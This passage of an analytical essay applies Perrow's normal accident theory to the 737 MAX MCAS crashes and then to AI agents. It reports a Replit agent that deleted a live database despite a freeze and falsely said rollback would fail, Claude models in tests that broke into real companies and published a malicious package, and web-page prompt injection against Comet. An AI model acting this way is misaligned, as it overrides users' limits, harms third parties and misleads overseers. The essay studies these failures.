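| FAA | Enforce safety requirements | Independent oversight of work it had delegated to Boeing, and knowledge of how MCAS behaved |
| Boeing | Design and assess the function | A second sensor input, and a hazard rating that would have required one |
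| Crew | Control the aircraft | A description of MCAS, training on it and an alert about faulty data |

The study concludes that inadequate control and weak feedback caused the accidents, rather than a single software error. It arranges the evidence usefully but is weak support for Leveson against Perrow. It took its facts from the official investigations and sorted them into the model's categories, without comparing the result with any prediction from Perrow's theory. Nearly any accident would show inadequate control somewhere if examined this way.

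Dulac and colleagues criticize Perrow more directly, arguing that he was too pessimistic. He considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, and rightly noticed that extra safety devices add complexity. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or add an interlock that blocks a dangerous action. They can limit the damage from an accident without predicting every cause, just as a ship can carry lifeboats without anyone listing every way it might sink. A firm limit on MCAS's total movement would have been a protection of this kind.

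Perrow's defenders can accept nearly all of this. Dulac and colleagues recommend reducing interactive complexity and tight coupling, and credit Perrow with identifying both. STAMP shows where control was lost, and Perrow's properties help explain why a particular controller had trouble keeping it. In his terms, the pilots' incomplete understanding of the aircraft falls under interactive complexity, and the missing limit and bypassed column cutout fall under tight coupling.

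## What three flights and the redesign show

False angle-of-attack readings are known to have set off MCAS on three flights, two of which crashed. Lion Air operated the first two on consecutive days, using the same aircraft with the same faulty vane. The third, an Ethiopian Airlines flight, came four months after Boeing had told airlines about MCAS, with the software unchanged. Together, the flights are the nearest thing to an experiment on whether knowledge or slack matters more, though a poor one because the crews and airspeeds also differed.

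The Lion Air figures below come from KNKT, and the Ethiopian ones from *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the final report by Ethiopia's accident investigators, EAIB.

| | Lion Air 043 | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 28 October 2018 | 29 October 2018 | 10 March 2019 |
| Duration | About 96 minutes | About 11 minutes | About 6 minutes |
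| MCAS activations | 12 before the crew cut off the trim | At least 26 after the last flap retraction | 4, of which 3 moved the stabilizer |
| What the crew had to go on | Nothing about MCAS, but a briefing on the new vane | Nothing about MCAS, and an incomplete maintenance log | Boeing's bulletin and the FAA's directive |
| What the crew did | Used the trim cutout switches after 3 minutes 40 seconds | Trimmed nose-up at least 34 times but never used the switches | Used the switches after about 38 seconds, then turned the trim back on |
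| What stopped working | Autopilot and the captain's instruments | The column, once the trim was too far out | The hand wheel |
| Outcome | Landed | Crashed | Crashed |

Published counts of activations on flight 610 vary. The official count of 26 excludes one about three minutes earlier, when the flaps were briefly up.

### Lion Air 043

The captain's speed and altitude displays had failed on several recent flights, so an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left vane. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high. KNKT thinks a repair shop in Florida probably miscalibrated it. The engineer said the vane had passed its installation test, but the photographs he supplied as evidence showed a different aircraft.

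The stick shaker started as the aircraft left the ground and continued until it landed in Jakarta. The captain decided that his instruments were wrong and handed control to the first officer, whose display was reliable. The captain had discussed the new vane with the engineer before the flight, and KNKT believes this helped him identify the problem.

Once the flaps were up, the nose began to drop. A third pilot, in the observer's seat, warned that the aircraft was diving, and the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold. The captain noticed that the stabilizer moved nose-down by itself a few seconds after each correction. He treated this as a runaway stabilizer and used the trim cutout switches. Some minutes later he turned the electric trim back on, and the nose-down movement returned almost at once. He cut it off again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

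The captain never found out that he had stopped MCAS. In his safety report he wrote that the Speed Trim System had been running in the wrong direction, and he suspected that the difference between the two airspeed readings was the cause. His diagnosis was wrong, but the cutout switches still worked because they disconnect the trim motor whatever is commanding it. This gives some support, but not strong support, to Boeing's view that crews could manage a false activation without having heard of MCAS, since these pilots needed 12 activations to recognise a problem that Boeing had expected a crew to counter within seconds.

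Because there was no accident, the disclosure and slack tests have to run in reverse, by asking what the crew could not have done without. They did not know about MCAS, so that knowledge could not have saved them. Their slack was a spare pilot with time to watch the aircraft and a hand wheel that still turned. Secrecy alone was therefore not enough to cause a crash. But the conversation with the engineer complicates the comparison, because it was a small disclosure and nobody can tell whether it helped more than the third pilot did.

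### Lion Air 610

The next crew had less information than they should have, and Boeing was only partly responsible. The captain of flight 043 had left the stick shaker and his use of the cutout switches out of the maintenance log. After landing, somebody returned the switches to their normal position, so nothing in the cockpit showed what had happened. The captain did mention the trim in a safety report he filed overnight. The airline's safety department acknowledged the report at about 8.30 in the morning, two hours after the aircraft crashed.

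The captain of flight 610 had flu. The airline had called the first officer at four in the morning to change his schedule. About a minute after take-off, the captain asked him to carry out the opening steps of the unreliable-airspeed checklist from memory. The first officer did not, and 3 minutes and 40 seconds passed before he found the page and began to read. The previous crew had solved the problem in the same amount of time. The crew of flight 610 had not declared an emergency, and air traffic controllers gave them eight heading changes in the meantime.

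The captain kept the stabilizer above 5 units for most of this time, then handed over without telling the first officer how much trim the aircraft needed. The first officer trimmed too little, and the pull on his column rose from 65 pounds to 82 and then 93 over successive activations. The recording stopped about a minute after he took control.

Knowing about MCAS would probably have saved this flight. The previous crew had the same fault in the same aircraft and recovered once they recognised that the stabilizer was moving by itself. The captain also brought the aircraft close to trim many times, so he could have used the cutout switches without leaving the first officer to hold a heavy control column. A full entry in the maintenance log might have been enough, even if it didn't name MCAS, because the crew needed to know what the aircraft would do and which switches would stop it.

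The slack test is also positive, because a working column cutout would probably have stopped the stabilizer when the captain first pulled back. Flight 610 is therefore the best evidence for classing hidden automation as both interactive complexity and tight coupling.

The crew's performance weakens the inference. The first officer's training records mention difficulty flying manually and finding the right checklist, and KNKT lists handling, checklist use and communication among the contributing factors. A more skilled crew might have survived with the same information. But an aircraft maker has to design for the pilots airlines employ, and this first officer had more than 4,000 hours on the 737.

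### The warning of November 2018

Boeing's bulletin of 6 November 2018 directed pilots to the runaway stabilizer checklist for uncommanded nose-down trim caused by a false angle-of-attack reading. The FAA then issued an emergency directive. According to EAIB's summary of the directive, a single false high reading could cause repeated nose-down commands, make the aircraft difficult to control and possibly cause it to hit the ground. Neither the bulletin's title nor EAIB's summary names MCAS, though Boeing's later message to airlines does.

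Ethiopian Airlines recorded that it had complied with the directive by revising the flight manual, apparently on 8 November. Its pilots therefore had access to a written description of the symptom and the remedy.

The captain of Ethiopian 302 had his last simulator check on 1 October 2018, four weeks before the Lion Air crash. The first officer had his on 3 December, after the warning. The captain was 29 and had 8,122 flying hours, 103 of them on the MAX. The first officer was 25 and had 361 hours in total.

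### Ethiopian 302

The left vane failed just after take-off, and the captain got the autopilot to engage on the third attempt. It stayed on for 32 seconds, during which the false reading caused it to lower the nose to reach a false minimum speed. MCAS activated four seconds after the autopilot disconnected, as the flaps finished retracting.

| Time after first activation | Event | Stabilizer position |
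|---|---|---|
| 0 s | First activation begins | 4.6 units |
| 9 s | First activation ends, with the captain pulling about 90 pounds | 2.1 units |
| 14 s | Captain trims for about two seconds | 2.3 units |
| 22 s | Second activation begins | 2.3 units |
| 28 s | Captain starts to trim for nine seconds | Moving nose-up |
| 38 s | Crew uses the trim cutout switches | 2.3 units |
| 43 s | Third activation, with no effect | 2.3 units |
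| 107 s | First officer tries to trim by hand, without success | 2.3 units |
| About 191 s | Electric trim is on again | 2.3 units |
| 201 s | Fourth activation begins and lasts about five seconds | 2.3, falling to 1.0 |
| 224 s | Recording stops | |

The first officer suggested the cutout switches. The crew used them nearly six times sooner than the crew of Lion Air 043, as one would expect if the November warning had worked. This does not prove that the warning worked, because the runaway checklist was much older and the Lion Air captain had found the checklist unaided.

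The switches stopped MCAS but left the stabilizer halfway between its earlier position and the nose-down stop. At the normal rate of the pilot's electric trim, undoing the rest of the movement would have taken

(4.6 − 2.3) ÷ 0.2 = 11.5 seconds.

If the captain had held the thumb switch for about 12 seconds longer, he could have restored the trim and then used the cutout switches during the five-second pause before MCAS activated again. Instead, both pilots pulled on their control columns for two and a half minutes with an average force of 94 pounds. The hand wheel was their only remaining way to move the stabilizer, and the first officer gave up on it after nine seconds.

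The Ethiopian crew then turned the electric trim back on when they were already struggling to keep the nose up. The captain of Lion Air 043 had also turned it back on, but his aircraft was under control and he cut the trim off again. The Ethiopian crew pressed the trim switch only briefly, twice, and about five seconds later MCAS moved the stabilizer further nose-down. Their aircraft was soon descending at more than 30,000 feet a minute.

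The warning from Boeing and the FAA was not enough, because the crew recognised a trim problem, used the recommended switches and still crashed. But this was not a fair test of disclosure, since they had only a warning attached to an old checklist. They might well have survived if they had practised restoring the trim first and had known that a short press of the trim switch would bring MCAS back. The flight is therefore good evidence against relying on a bulletin, but much weaker evidence against disclosure in general.

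The slack test gives a clearer answer. Suppose that MCAS had been able to activate only once, and that the captain had still trimmed for nine seconds from 2.3 units. The stabilizer would have reached

2.3 + (9 × 0.2) = 4.1 units,

only half a unit from where it started. This assumes that he would have trimmed for as long without a second activation to alarm him. Even if he had not, the aircraft would have got no further out of trim while he decided what to do.

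### Was the crew at fault?

Airspeed is the main confounder. The engines stayed near their take-off setting for most of the flight, and the aircraft passed its maximum operating speed of 340 knots about 80 seconds after the first activation. Both pilots remarked on the speed, but the aircraft stayed above the limit for the rest of the flight. If the crew had slowed down, they might have been able to turn the hand wheel, which is stiffer at high speed.

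Investigators disagreed publicly about how much this mattered. The Ethiopian report names only MCAS as the probable cause, according to the flight-tracking service Flightradar24. The US board published its own comments after the Ethiopian bureau left them out of the report (NTSB, 2022). A month later, it added further objections and repeated its complaint that the investigation paid too little attention to human performance (NTSB, 2023). The BEA, the French investigation bureau that had read out the flight recorders, also published separate comments and wanted a closer look at the pilots' performance.

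The Ethiopian report contains evidence for this criticism, including the crew's attempts to engage the autopilot while the stick shaker was warning of a stall. But it also shows that the false reading from the same vane disrupted automatic thrust control. The reading made the left and right airspeeds disagree, so the flight management computer stopped sending valid commands to the autothrottle, which normally adjusts engine power. The autothrottle remained armed, and the crew got no explicit alert that it had stopped responding. The left airspeed display also read more than 20 knots low.

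The excess speed was therefore partly a lapse by the pilots and partly another effect of the common-mode vane. The vane's effect is evidence of interactive complexity, but not of hidden authority. MCAS had nothing to do with the autothrottle, so even a perfect description of MCAS would not have told the crew about this effect.

If the American and French investigators are right about the crew, the flight is weaker evidence of what informed pilots in general would have done, but that would not mean the design had enough slack.

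### Twenty-nine flights without MCAS

False readings had rarely been so dangerous. Peter Lemme, a former Boeing engineer, counts about 30 earlier false high readings on Boeing aircraft over 18 years, none of which led to a significant incident. Boeing's records, as KNKT reproduces them, list 27 on 737s and three on 757s and 767s, but one of these 30 is Lion Air 043, so the count needs a small correction. The other 29 were on older models, which did not have the MAX's version of MCAS.

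On one flight that continued to its destination, the pilots put up with the noise for about 40 minutes and then pulled a circuit breaker to silence it. A false reading was a nuisance they could deal with when it suited them.

Adding the two crashes to Boeing's list gives 32 flights, three of them on the MAX. If MCAS had made no difference, the chance that both crashes would fall among the three MAX flights would be

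(3 × 2) ÷ (32 × 31) = 0.006, or about 1 in 165.

The calculation is rough because two of the three MAX flights shared a vane, Boeing's list may be incomplete, and some of the stick-shaker warnings on it may have had causes other than a bad vane. Even so, it is hard to argue that the MAX crews were simply unlucky or unusually weak.

The old record may also have made the vane look safer than it was. KNKT elsewhere counts 25 stick-shaker events on 737s in 17 years, during more than 240 million flight hours. That is about one in ten million hours, a hundredth of the failure rate in Boeing's own analysis. But the record was reassuring only about a vane whose false readings produced warnings. Once Boeing connected the vane to the stabilizer, the same failure could also move the stabilizer, and the earlier flights offered no experience of that. KNKT argues instead that Boeing should have examined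 vane failures because they had already happened so often.

### What the redesign repaired

Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months after the Ethiopian crash. KNKT lists the changes Boeing was planning in October 2019, when Boeing still intended to rely on computer-based training. By the time it cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, the FAA also required pilots to train in a simulator.

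| Change | What it repairs | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS compares both vanes and stays off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more | Dependence on a single vane | Interactive complexity, or neither |
| One activation for each high-angle event | Repeated nose-down movement | Tight coupling |
| MCAS cannot move the stabilizer further than the pilot can counter with the column | Authority that could overpower the pilot | Tight coupling |
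| Every aircraft has a working alert for disagreeing vanes | Missing information about the fault | Interactive complexity |
| Manuals describe MCAS, and pilots train for it in a simulator | Secrecy and lack of practice | Interactive complexity, and some slack |

Comparing the two vanes would have prevented both crashes by itself, because their readings differed by far more than the new threshold on all three flights. Neither the disclosure test nor the slack test measures this change, since it keeps MCAS from starting and gives pilots no new knowledge of MCAS and no more time.

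In Perrow's terms, the redesign removed an unwanted interaction, since a single bad vane can still set off the stick shaker but can no longer move the stabilizer. Those who think Perrow's theory does not apply will call it an ordinary fail-safe repair that Boeing should have made in the first place. Both descriptions are accurate, and the redesign gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

The two limits on MCAS are easier to classify. On Lion Air 610, the first activation moved the stabilizer from 6.1 to 3.8 units, and the captain recovered 0.9 units with a five-second press of the switch. If MCAS had then stayed off, he would not have needed to know why the stabilizer had moved. He would have been left with a false stall warning and disagreeing instruments, much like the crews of the 29 older aircraft.

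Training is harder to classify in Perrow's terms because it both gives pilots information and makes them faster. A crew that has practised restoring the trim before using the cutout switches can still use the hand wheel. The alert for disagreeing vanes is useful mainly when combined with training. On the Lion Air aircraft, the alert would also have helped the mechanics, because their procedure for it required them to check the vane's readings, while the procedures they followed for the airspeed and altitude warnings did not.

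After the first crash, regulators let the MAX keep flying with a warning to pilots, but after the second they judged that disclosure alone was not enough and grounded it until Boeing had changed the software. They may have been right, but we can't confirm that from the aircraft's record since then, because all the changes were made together. The new limits on MCAS also make disclosure less critical than it was in 2018, because a pilot who has forgotten everything about the system should now be able to hold the nose up with the column before working out the cause.

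## What each classification predicts for AI products and agents

It is hard to test Perrow's two properties against each other using the 737 MAX, because only three flights had the fault and Boeing made its repairs all at once. This is easier with AI products, because vendors change them often and can add a warning, an approval step or an undo button while leaving the rest alone. To use such changes as evidence, researchers first have to define Perrow's properties as features that an outsider could look for in a product.

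### Perrow's traits in software

| Property | Perrow's trait | Feature of an AI product |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive complexity | Common-mode connections | One set of login credentials, or one AI model, serves many tasks |
| Interactive complexity | Interconnected subsystems | Memory or context carries text from one task into another |
| Interactive complexity | Indirect information | The product switches models silently |
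| Interactive complexity | Multiple controls that interact | The vendor changes the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request |
| Interactive complexity | Limited understanding | The product shortens the agent's working context, the text it can draw on, and users cannot tell what is left |
| Tight coupling | The process cannot wait | The agent acts faster than a person can follow |
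| Tight coupling | Few substitutes or ways to recover | Actions are irreversible |
| Tight coupling | Buffers exist only where designers put them | Approval steps, stop controls and rollback to an earlier state |

A hidden feature does not by itself make a product interactively complex. If a chatbot switches models and only its tone changes, the user has one odd symptom to deal with. But when an agent switches models halfway through a job, the new model takes over the old one's files, logins and unfinished plan, and a mistake could come from any of them.

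### Hidden authority in AI products

In AI products, hidden authority is often control over the product itself, such as which model answers or what it remembers. This control is less dramatic than moving a stabilizer, but it affects everything an agent does afterwards.

Model switching is a good example. In September 2025, OpenAI was testing a system that switched ChatGPT users to a different model for individual messages when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional subjects. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained this after strong reactions from users, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). He said ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had already announced this kind of routing, but as a safeguard for moments of acute distress. The system's authority was therefore partly hidden, because someone who had read the announcement would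 have underestimated how often it switched models.

Changes to standing instructions are harder for users to notice. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic tried to make Claude Code, its programming agent, less wordy by adding a line to its instructions that limited text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. Later tests showed a 3 per cent drop in quality, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. Anthropic removed the line after four days and explained the change to users in a public review of recent complaints.

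The same review covered automatic shortening. On 26 March Anthropic began clearing Claude's older reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so that the sessions would resume faster. As Willison (2026) points out, a bug repeated the clearing at every turn, which made Claude seem forgetful. If Anthropic did not tell users about the clearing, the intended version was hidden authority. The repetition was a defect, but users could not distinguish it from the intended clearing.

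Anthropic also had trouble tracing the problem. Its changes reached different users at different times, so their combined effect looked like a general decline, and the company's own tests did not reproduce it at first. The episode unfolded over weeks and meets even the strict reading of interactive complexity, which requires that an interaction surprise the designers.

Another change shows that slack can depend on disclosure, because users have to know about a change before they can reverse it. In early March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of effort Claude put into a task. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude Code users could raise the setting again, but Pro subscribers using Claude's desktop version could not. The head of Claude Code described the change when responding to complaints.

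Shared access to accounts is the kind of authority most like that of MCAS, because it reaches outside the product. Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent, can work with services that a user connects to it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which text on a malicious web page could act as a command, and others that used web addresses to extract data from connected services. Users knew that Comet could reach the accounts they had connected, but it was much less obvious that a stranger's web page could direct that access. Perplexity had published research on defending against such attacks, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet itself.

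### What the AI Agent Index found

The Index is the most systematic record of what developers disclose about their agents. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used agents available by the end of 2025. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries. The gaps were largest for agents that companies build into their own workflows (66 per cent) and smallest for chat products (44 per cent).

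| What developers had made public | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way for users to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| No stop option, although the agent acts autonomously | 4 |
| Detailed traces of the agent's actions | 10 |
| A safety document about the agent, not just its underlying model | 4 |
| No results from internal safety tests | 25 |
| No information on testing by outsiders | 23 |

The Index also grades autonomy on a five-level scale, from a user who directs every step to one who only watches. Chat assistants mostly operate at the lower levels and wait for the user between turns. Browser agents operate at the top two, and users of Comet cannot easily intervene once a task has begun. Workplace agents change level after deployment, because a person designs them step by step but they may then start by themselves when an email arrives or a record changes. HubSpot's Breeze, for example,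 requires approval by default, but agents that start automatically can work in the background without approval. A colleague who relies on the same records may not know this, even though the person who set up the agent does.

Nearly all of the 30 agents depend on three model families (GPT, Claude and Gemini). Perrow would call this a common-mode connection, since one faulty update could disrupt many products whose users don't know that the products share a component.

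These figures describe public documents, and Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents. A product may have a stop button that its developer never documented, and business customers may receive details privately. Only four of the 30 agents' developers sent substantive corrections. The Index is therefore better evidence about disclosure than about coupling.

### What an agent can undo

To assess coupling, one needs to know which actions people can reverse. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 agent tools into five classes. All use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. The lowest class covers actions such as reading a file, and the highest includes sending content to outsiders, which no backup can undo. Of the 203 tools above the lowest class, 115 (57 per cent) were in the highest. These ratings are drafts. When one author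 reviewed a sample with AI help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched, and most of the others were higher.

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for fully undoing an action. Somebody must have a complete record of the earlier state, the user must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. The conditions show how undo can itself become an interacting part. If an agent edits a shared file, a colleague adds a paragraph, and the user then restores the old version, the restore removes the colleague's paragraph along with the agent's mistake. In the experiments, restoring a saved copy erased later edits in this way, while merging the versions kept those in separate paragraphs.

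They also replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see when different rules would have required approval. A rule that mainly distinguished reading from writing would have required it before the harmful action in 18 of 29 successful attacks. A second rule, which also took into account what the agent had read earlier, caught all 29 by requiring approval before any later step that could send data to an unapproved destination. The improvement depended entirely on treating web visits as a way for data to leak, but it is plausible that whether an action is reversible can depend on what came before it.

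The price was 1,904 requests over 1,209 harmless runs, or

1,904 ÷ 1,209 = 1.6 requests per run,

only nine more in total than under the simpler rule. Because this was a replay, nobody actually read the requests, and it cannot show whether people would have refused the right ones.

### Who has applied Perrow to AI

*Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (Maas, 2018) applied normal accident theory to AI well before agents became common. It stressed both interactive complexity and tight coupling, arguing that AI systems were opaque and acted so fast that a supervisor might not stop an error in time. It made an exception for uses such as advising courts on sentences, where an algorithm could be badly biased but people acted on its output slowly enough to spot mistakes. Since the algorithm is just as opaque in a courtroom, the exception depends on slack, the extra time people have to catch errors.

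Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, leaned towards interactive complexity. In their account, normal accidents are distinct because operators cannot comprehend the events leading to them, and a larger role for AI makes a system harder to comprehend. They also warned that an AI that gives a misleading reason for a failure is harder to fix than one that reports only that something has gone wrong.

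Two years later, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, judged AI to be complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few systems connected one model to another. They expected that to change, and their judgment is already outdated because agents now routinely act through other software. They defined coupling as interdependence, as the engineers who criticise Perrow do. However, their remedy, a screen asking the user to confirm an action, adds slack in Perrow's sense.

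*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) attributed accidents to complexity but emphasized keeping them from cascading, which is more a matter of coupling. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Kenton, Krakovna and colleagues (2024) drew on Maas and listed remedies for both complexity and coupling: AI that people can interpret, less integration into important social functions, and limits on autonomy and speed.

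Recent work on agents is just as divided. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) stresses interaction and argues that a group of safe agents may not be a safe group, and that a new model version can change how the whole group behaves. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) warns of "strong coupling", but uses the term for agents that trust one another too readily and so spread errors, which is again closer to interdependence than to a lack of slack. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) is closer to what Perrow meant by tight coupling. A chatbot's user can read a wrong answer and discard it, whereas an agent may already have deleted the record or sent the payment, and such an early step limits every later correction.

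An imagined case in SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026) combines interactive complexity and tight coupling. A database slows down at night. One agent adds capacity, a second removes some as waste, and a third sends more traffic through the same database. Each agent works as designed, but the database goes down within two minutes, before the engineer on duty understands the first alert.

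*Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), a post on the reliability blog Surfing Complexity, puts more weight on complexity and cites the 737 MAX. It predicts an outage in which agents try to repair a system, make it worse, and keep acting after people step in, so that engineers have to counteract the agents while fixing the fault. This closely resembles a pilot trimming against MCAS, although the engineers would know that the agents existed.

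The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) also emphasises complexity, and argues that society should learn from such accidents. It hardly discusses coupling, the other half of Perrow's term. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more careful, pointing out that anyone who applies Perrow to a particular AI system has to describe the interactions involved.

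*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) attributes disasters mainly to management. It calls it a misconception that disasters such as Chernobyl and *Challenger* came from unforeseeable interactions. It argues that people knew of the hazards but did not act, for social, political and economic reasons, and it presents the Boeing 737 MAX as a case of bad incentives. It still borrows Perrow's idea that failure is a normal behaviour of a system.

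Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, describe how an organisation comes to accept a risky practice because nothing has gone wrong yet. They find the same four causes at Boeing, NASA and AI companies: pressure to produce, false comfort from past success, weakening outside oversight, and "structural secrecy", in which the division of labour keeps warnings from the people who could act on them. Structural secrecy helps explain how a function can stay hidden without anyone deciding to hide it. But they chose three famous disasters, and they acknowledge that such cases cannot show how often accepting a risky practice ends in failure. They regard their account as complementary to Perrow's.

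### Four rival predictions

If interactive complexity dominates, agents should fail even when nobody is in a hurry. The failures should surprise even users who know what each function does on its own, because they result from how the functions interact. Failures should become rarer when vendors explain how the functions are connected, or separate the functions so that tasks no longer share logins and memory.

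If tight coupling dominates, failures should cluster in fast, irreversible actions, and how much users know should matter little. Delays, approval steps and undo should then help most.

If both matter, actions that are hidden and hard to reverse should cause the worst harm. Either remedy alone might prevent a particular accident, but users vary as flight crews do, so over thousands of tasks neither would prevent every failure.

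If neither property matters much, failures should come from defects that the vendor already knew about but put off fixing for commercial reasons. In a military example from the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot missile battery failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers, because its software lost precision after running for a long time. *Machine Failing* (2024) denies that this was a normal accident, even though the system was complex and tightly coupled. Specialists understood the error and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect operators to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

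Suppose a vendor counts harmful failures per 10,000 tasks and sorts them by whether users knew about the function and whether they could undo its effects. The hypothetical numbers below illustrate the four predictions.

| What dominates | Disclosed, reversible | Hidden, reversible | Disclosed, irreversible | Hidden, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive complexity | 2 | 20 | 3 | 21 |
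| Tight coupling | 2 | 3 | 20 | 21 |
| Both together | 2 | 5 | 5 | 21 |
| Neither | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

In the third row, hiding a function adds three failures if its effects are reversible, and making a disclosed function irreversible also adds three. If the two effects simply added up, the last column would show

2 + 3 + 3 = 8 failures.

The other 13 come from the combination. Either remedy would cut the 21 failures to 5, but it would take both to reach 2.

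Real failure counts would be harder to interpret. A mistaken email is hardly a failure if the user cancels it in time but may be a serious one if it is delivered, so a count of lasting harm is biased towards tight coupling. A fairer count would include the mistakes that users caught and how long they took to catch them.

The remedies for the two properties also overlap. An approval request makes the agent wait, but it also tells the user what the agent is about to do, so a fall in failures after a vendor adds approvals could be evidence of either tight coupling or interactive complexity. A plain delay or an undo button would better test whether slack helps. Approvals may also give the user neither useful time nor understanding. Maas describes operators of Patriot batteries in 2003 who trusted the system so much that they authorised even wrong requests out of habit.

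Testing the fourth prediction requires separate data, because a vendor can make a bad commercial decision about a function that is also hidden and irreversible. Failures could be divided by whether the vendor had received a specific warning. If hidden, irreversible actions still did the most harm among the failures without a warning, known defects would not fully explain the harm.

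## What AI failures show so far

Companies and journalists have described too few AI failures in enough detail for anyone to calculate failure rates for hidden and disclosed functions. One can still apply the disclosure and slack tests to the best-documented cases, as with the three MCAS flights. In most of these cases, either people misjudged a capability they knew the system had, or nobody knew the system had it. Boeing's case was different because the company withheld a function it understood.

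| Incident | What the system could do | Who knew beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, September 2025 | Switch models in the middle of a conversation | OpenAI, and in part anyone who had read its blog |
| Replit, July 2025 | Change a customer's live database | The customer, who had ordered a freeze on changes |
| UK government tests of Claude, reported August 2026 | Reach the internet | The testers, who had allowed it |
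| Anthropic's tests of Claude, January 2026 onwards | Reach the internet | Nobody |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Run instructions on a government server | Nobody, until an agent found the flaw |

Only the ChatGPT case clearly counts as hidden automated authority, because Anthropic did not know that an internet connection was open and so could not have disclosed it. This difference affects the remedy. A company can publish what it knows at any time, but it has to investigate to find problems it hasn't noticed.

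### A hidden function without an accident

OpenAI's blog post *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) gave partial notice of the model switching. It described sending some sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which spend longer working out an answer. According to The Decoder, users discovered for themselves that one of the replacements was "gpt-5-chat-safety". TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* adds that they could not turn the switching off. One user complained of "silent overrides".

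Each switch was temporary, and the harm was that paying customers did not get the model they had chosen. They had reason to complain, but this was hardly an accident in Perrow's sense.

Labeling each affected answer would have ended the secrecy, but users would still have been left with a model they did not want. An off switch would have restored their choice, but people in distress could then have turned off a safeguard meant for them.

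A later change distinguishes secrecy from lack of choice a little more clearly. On 13 February 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT with advance notice, though some of these users had wanted to keep it. Those users lost more than they would have in a temporary switch, even though the change wasn't secret. The notice gave them time to prepare but no way to keep the model in ChatGPT.

### A freeze that did not lock the database

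In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, whose software writes and runs programs from plain-language requests. Although he had declared a freeze on all changes, the agent deleted his live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported from his posts. When he questioned it, the agent replied that it had destroyed months of work "in seconds".

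It also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier state, would not work. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that "the rollback did work", and he got the data back.

Lemkin evidently knew that the agent could change things, because he ordered it to stop. He may not have known that the freeze was an instruction the agent could disregard rather than a lock on the database. He was a little like an official who knew about MCAS but had the wrong figure for its limit. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that deleting live data "should never be possible", so the company does not seem to have been hiding a feature.

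It is doubtful whether disclosure would have prevented the damage. Lemkin told Fortune that even if he had better understood how often AI tools make false statements, "the same things would have happened". He would, however, have challenged the agent's account of the damage and found the error sooner. A more specific warning that the freeze did not block the agent's access might have led him to disconnect the database or keep a separate copy.

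The slack test is easier to apply. If the software had refused to delete anything without Lemkin's approval, he would have kept the database even if he understood the agent no better. The rollback was also a form of slack, and it made the loss temporary. But the agent's false answer nearly made the rollback useless, since people do not use a remedy they think they do not have. The MAX crews likewise did not know that extending the flaps would stop MCAS.

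Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate the development database from the live one, improve its rollback system, and add a planning-only mode for the agent. Like the comparison of the two vanes on the redesigned MAX, separating the databases removes a dangerous connection instead of helping people cope with it. Better rollback adds slack, and the planning mode takes away the agent's authority to act while the user leaves that mode on.

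### The connection nobody knew was open

The clearest cases of authority that nobody knew about come from Anthropic's own safety testing. Before releasing a version of Claude, its AI model, Anthropic measures how well the model can break into computers. In a common exercise called capture the flag, the model has to find a secret on another machine inside a made-up company's network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes runs in which the prompt said that the network was a simulation with no internet access. The model did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment, and neither company knew.

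Anthropic published a longer assessment in September 2026, after finding a fourth incident. The four incidents took place in seven runs, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours.

| Model | What it did | How it behaved towards the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Broke into a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data | Kept going after recognising that the company was real |
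| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed | Kept treating the internet as a simulation |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped after concluding that the target was real |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems | Had tried to abort its task and could not |

The Mythos 5 run closely resembles Perrow's description of a system accident. The fictional company's instructions for new staff included installing a package from PyPI, the public site where most Python programmers get their packages, but no package of that name existed. This would have been a harmless clue on a sealed network, but the connection was open, so the model could publish its own package under that name and wait for the fictional company to install it.

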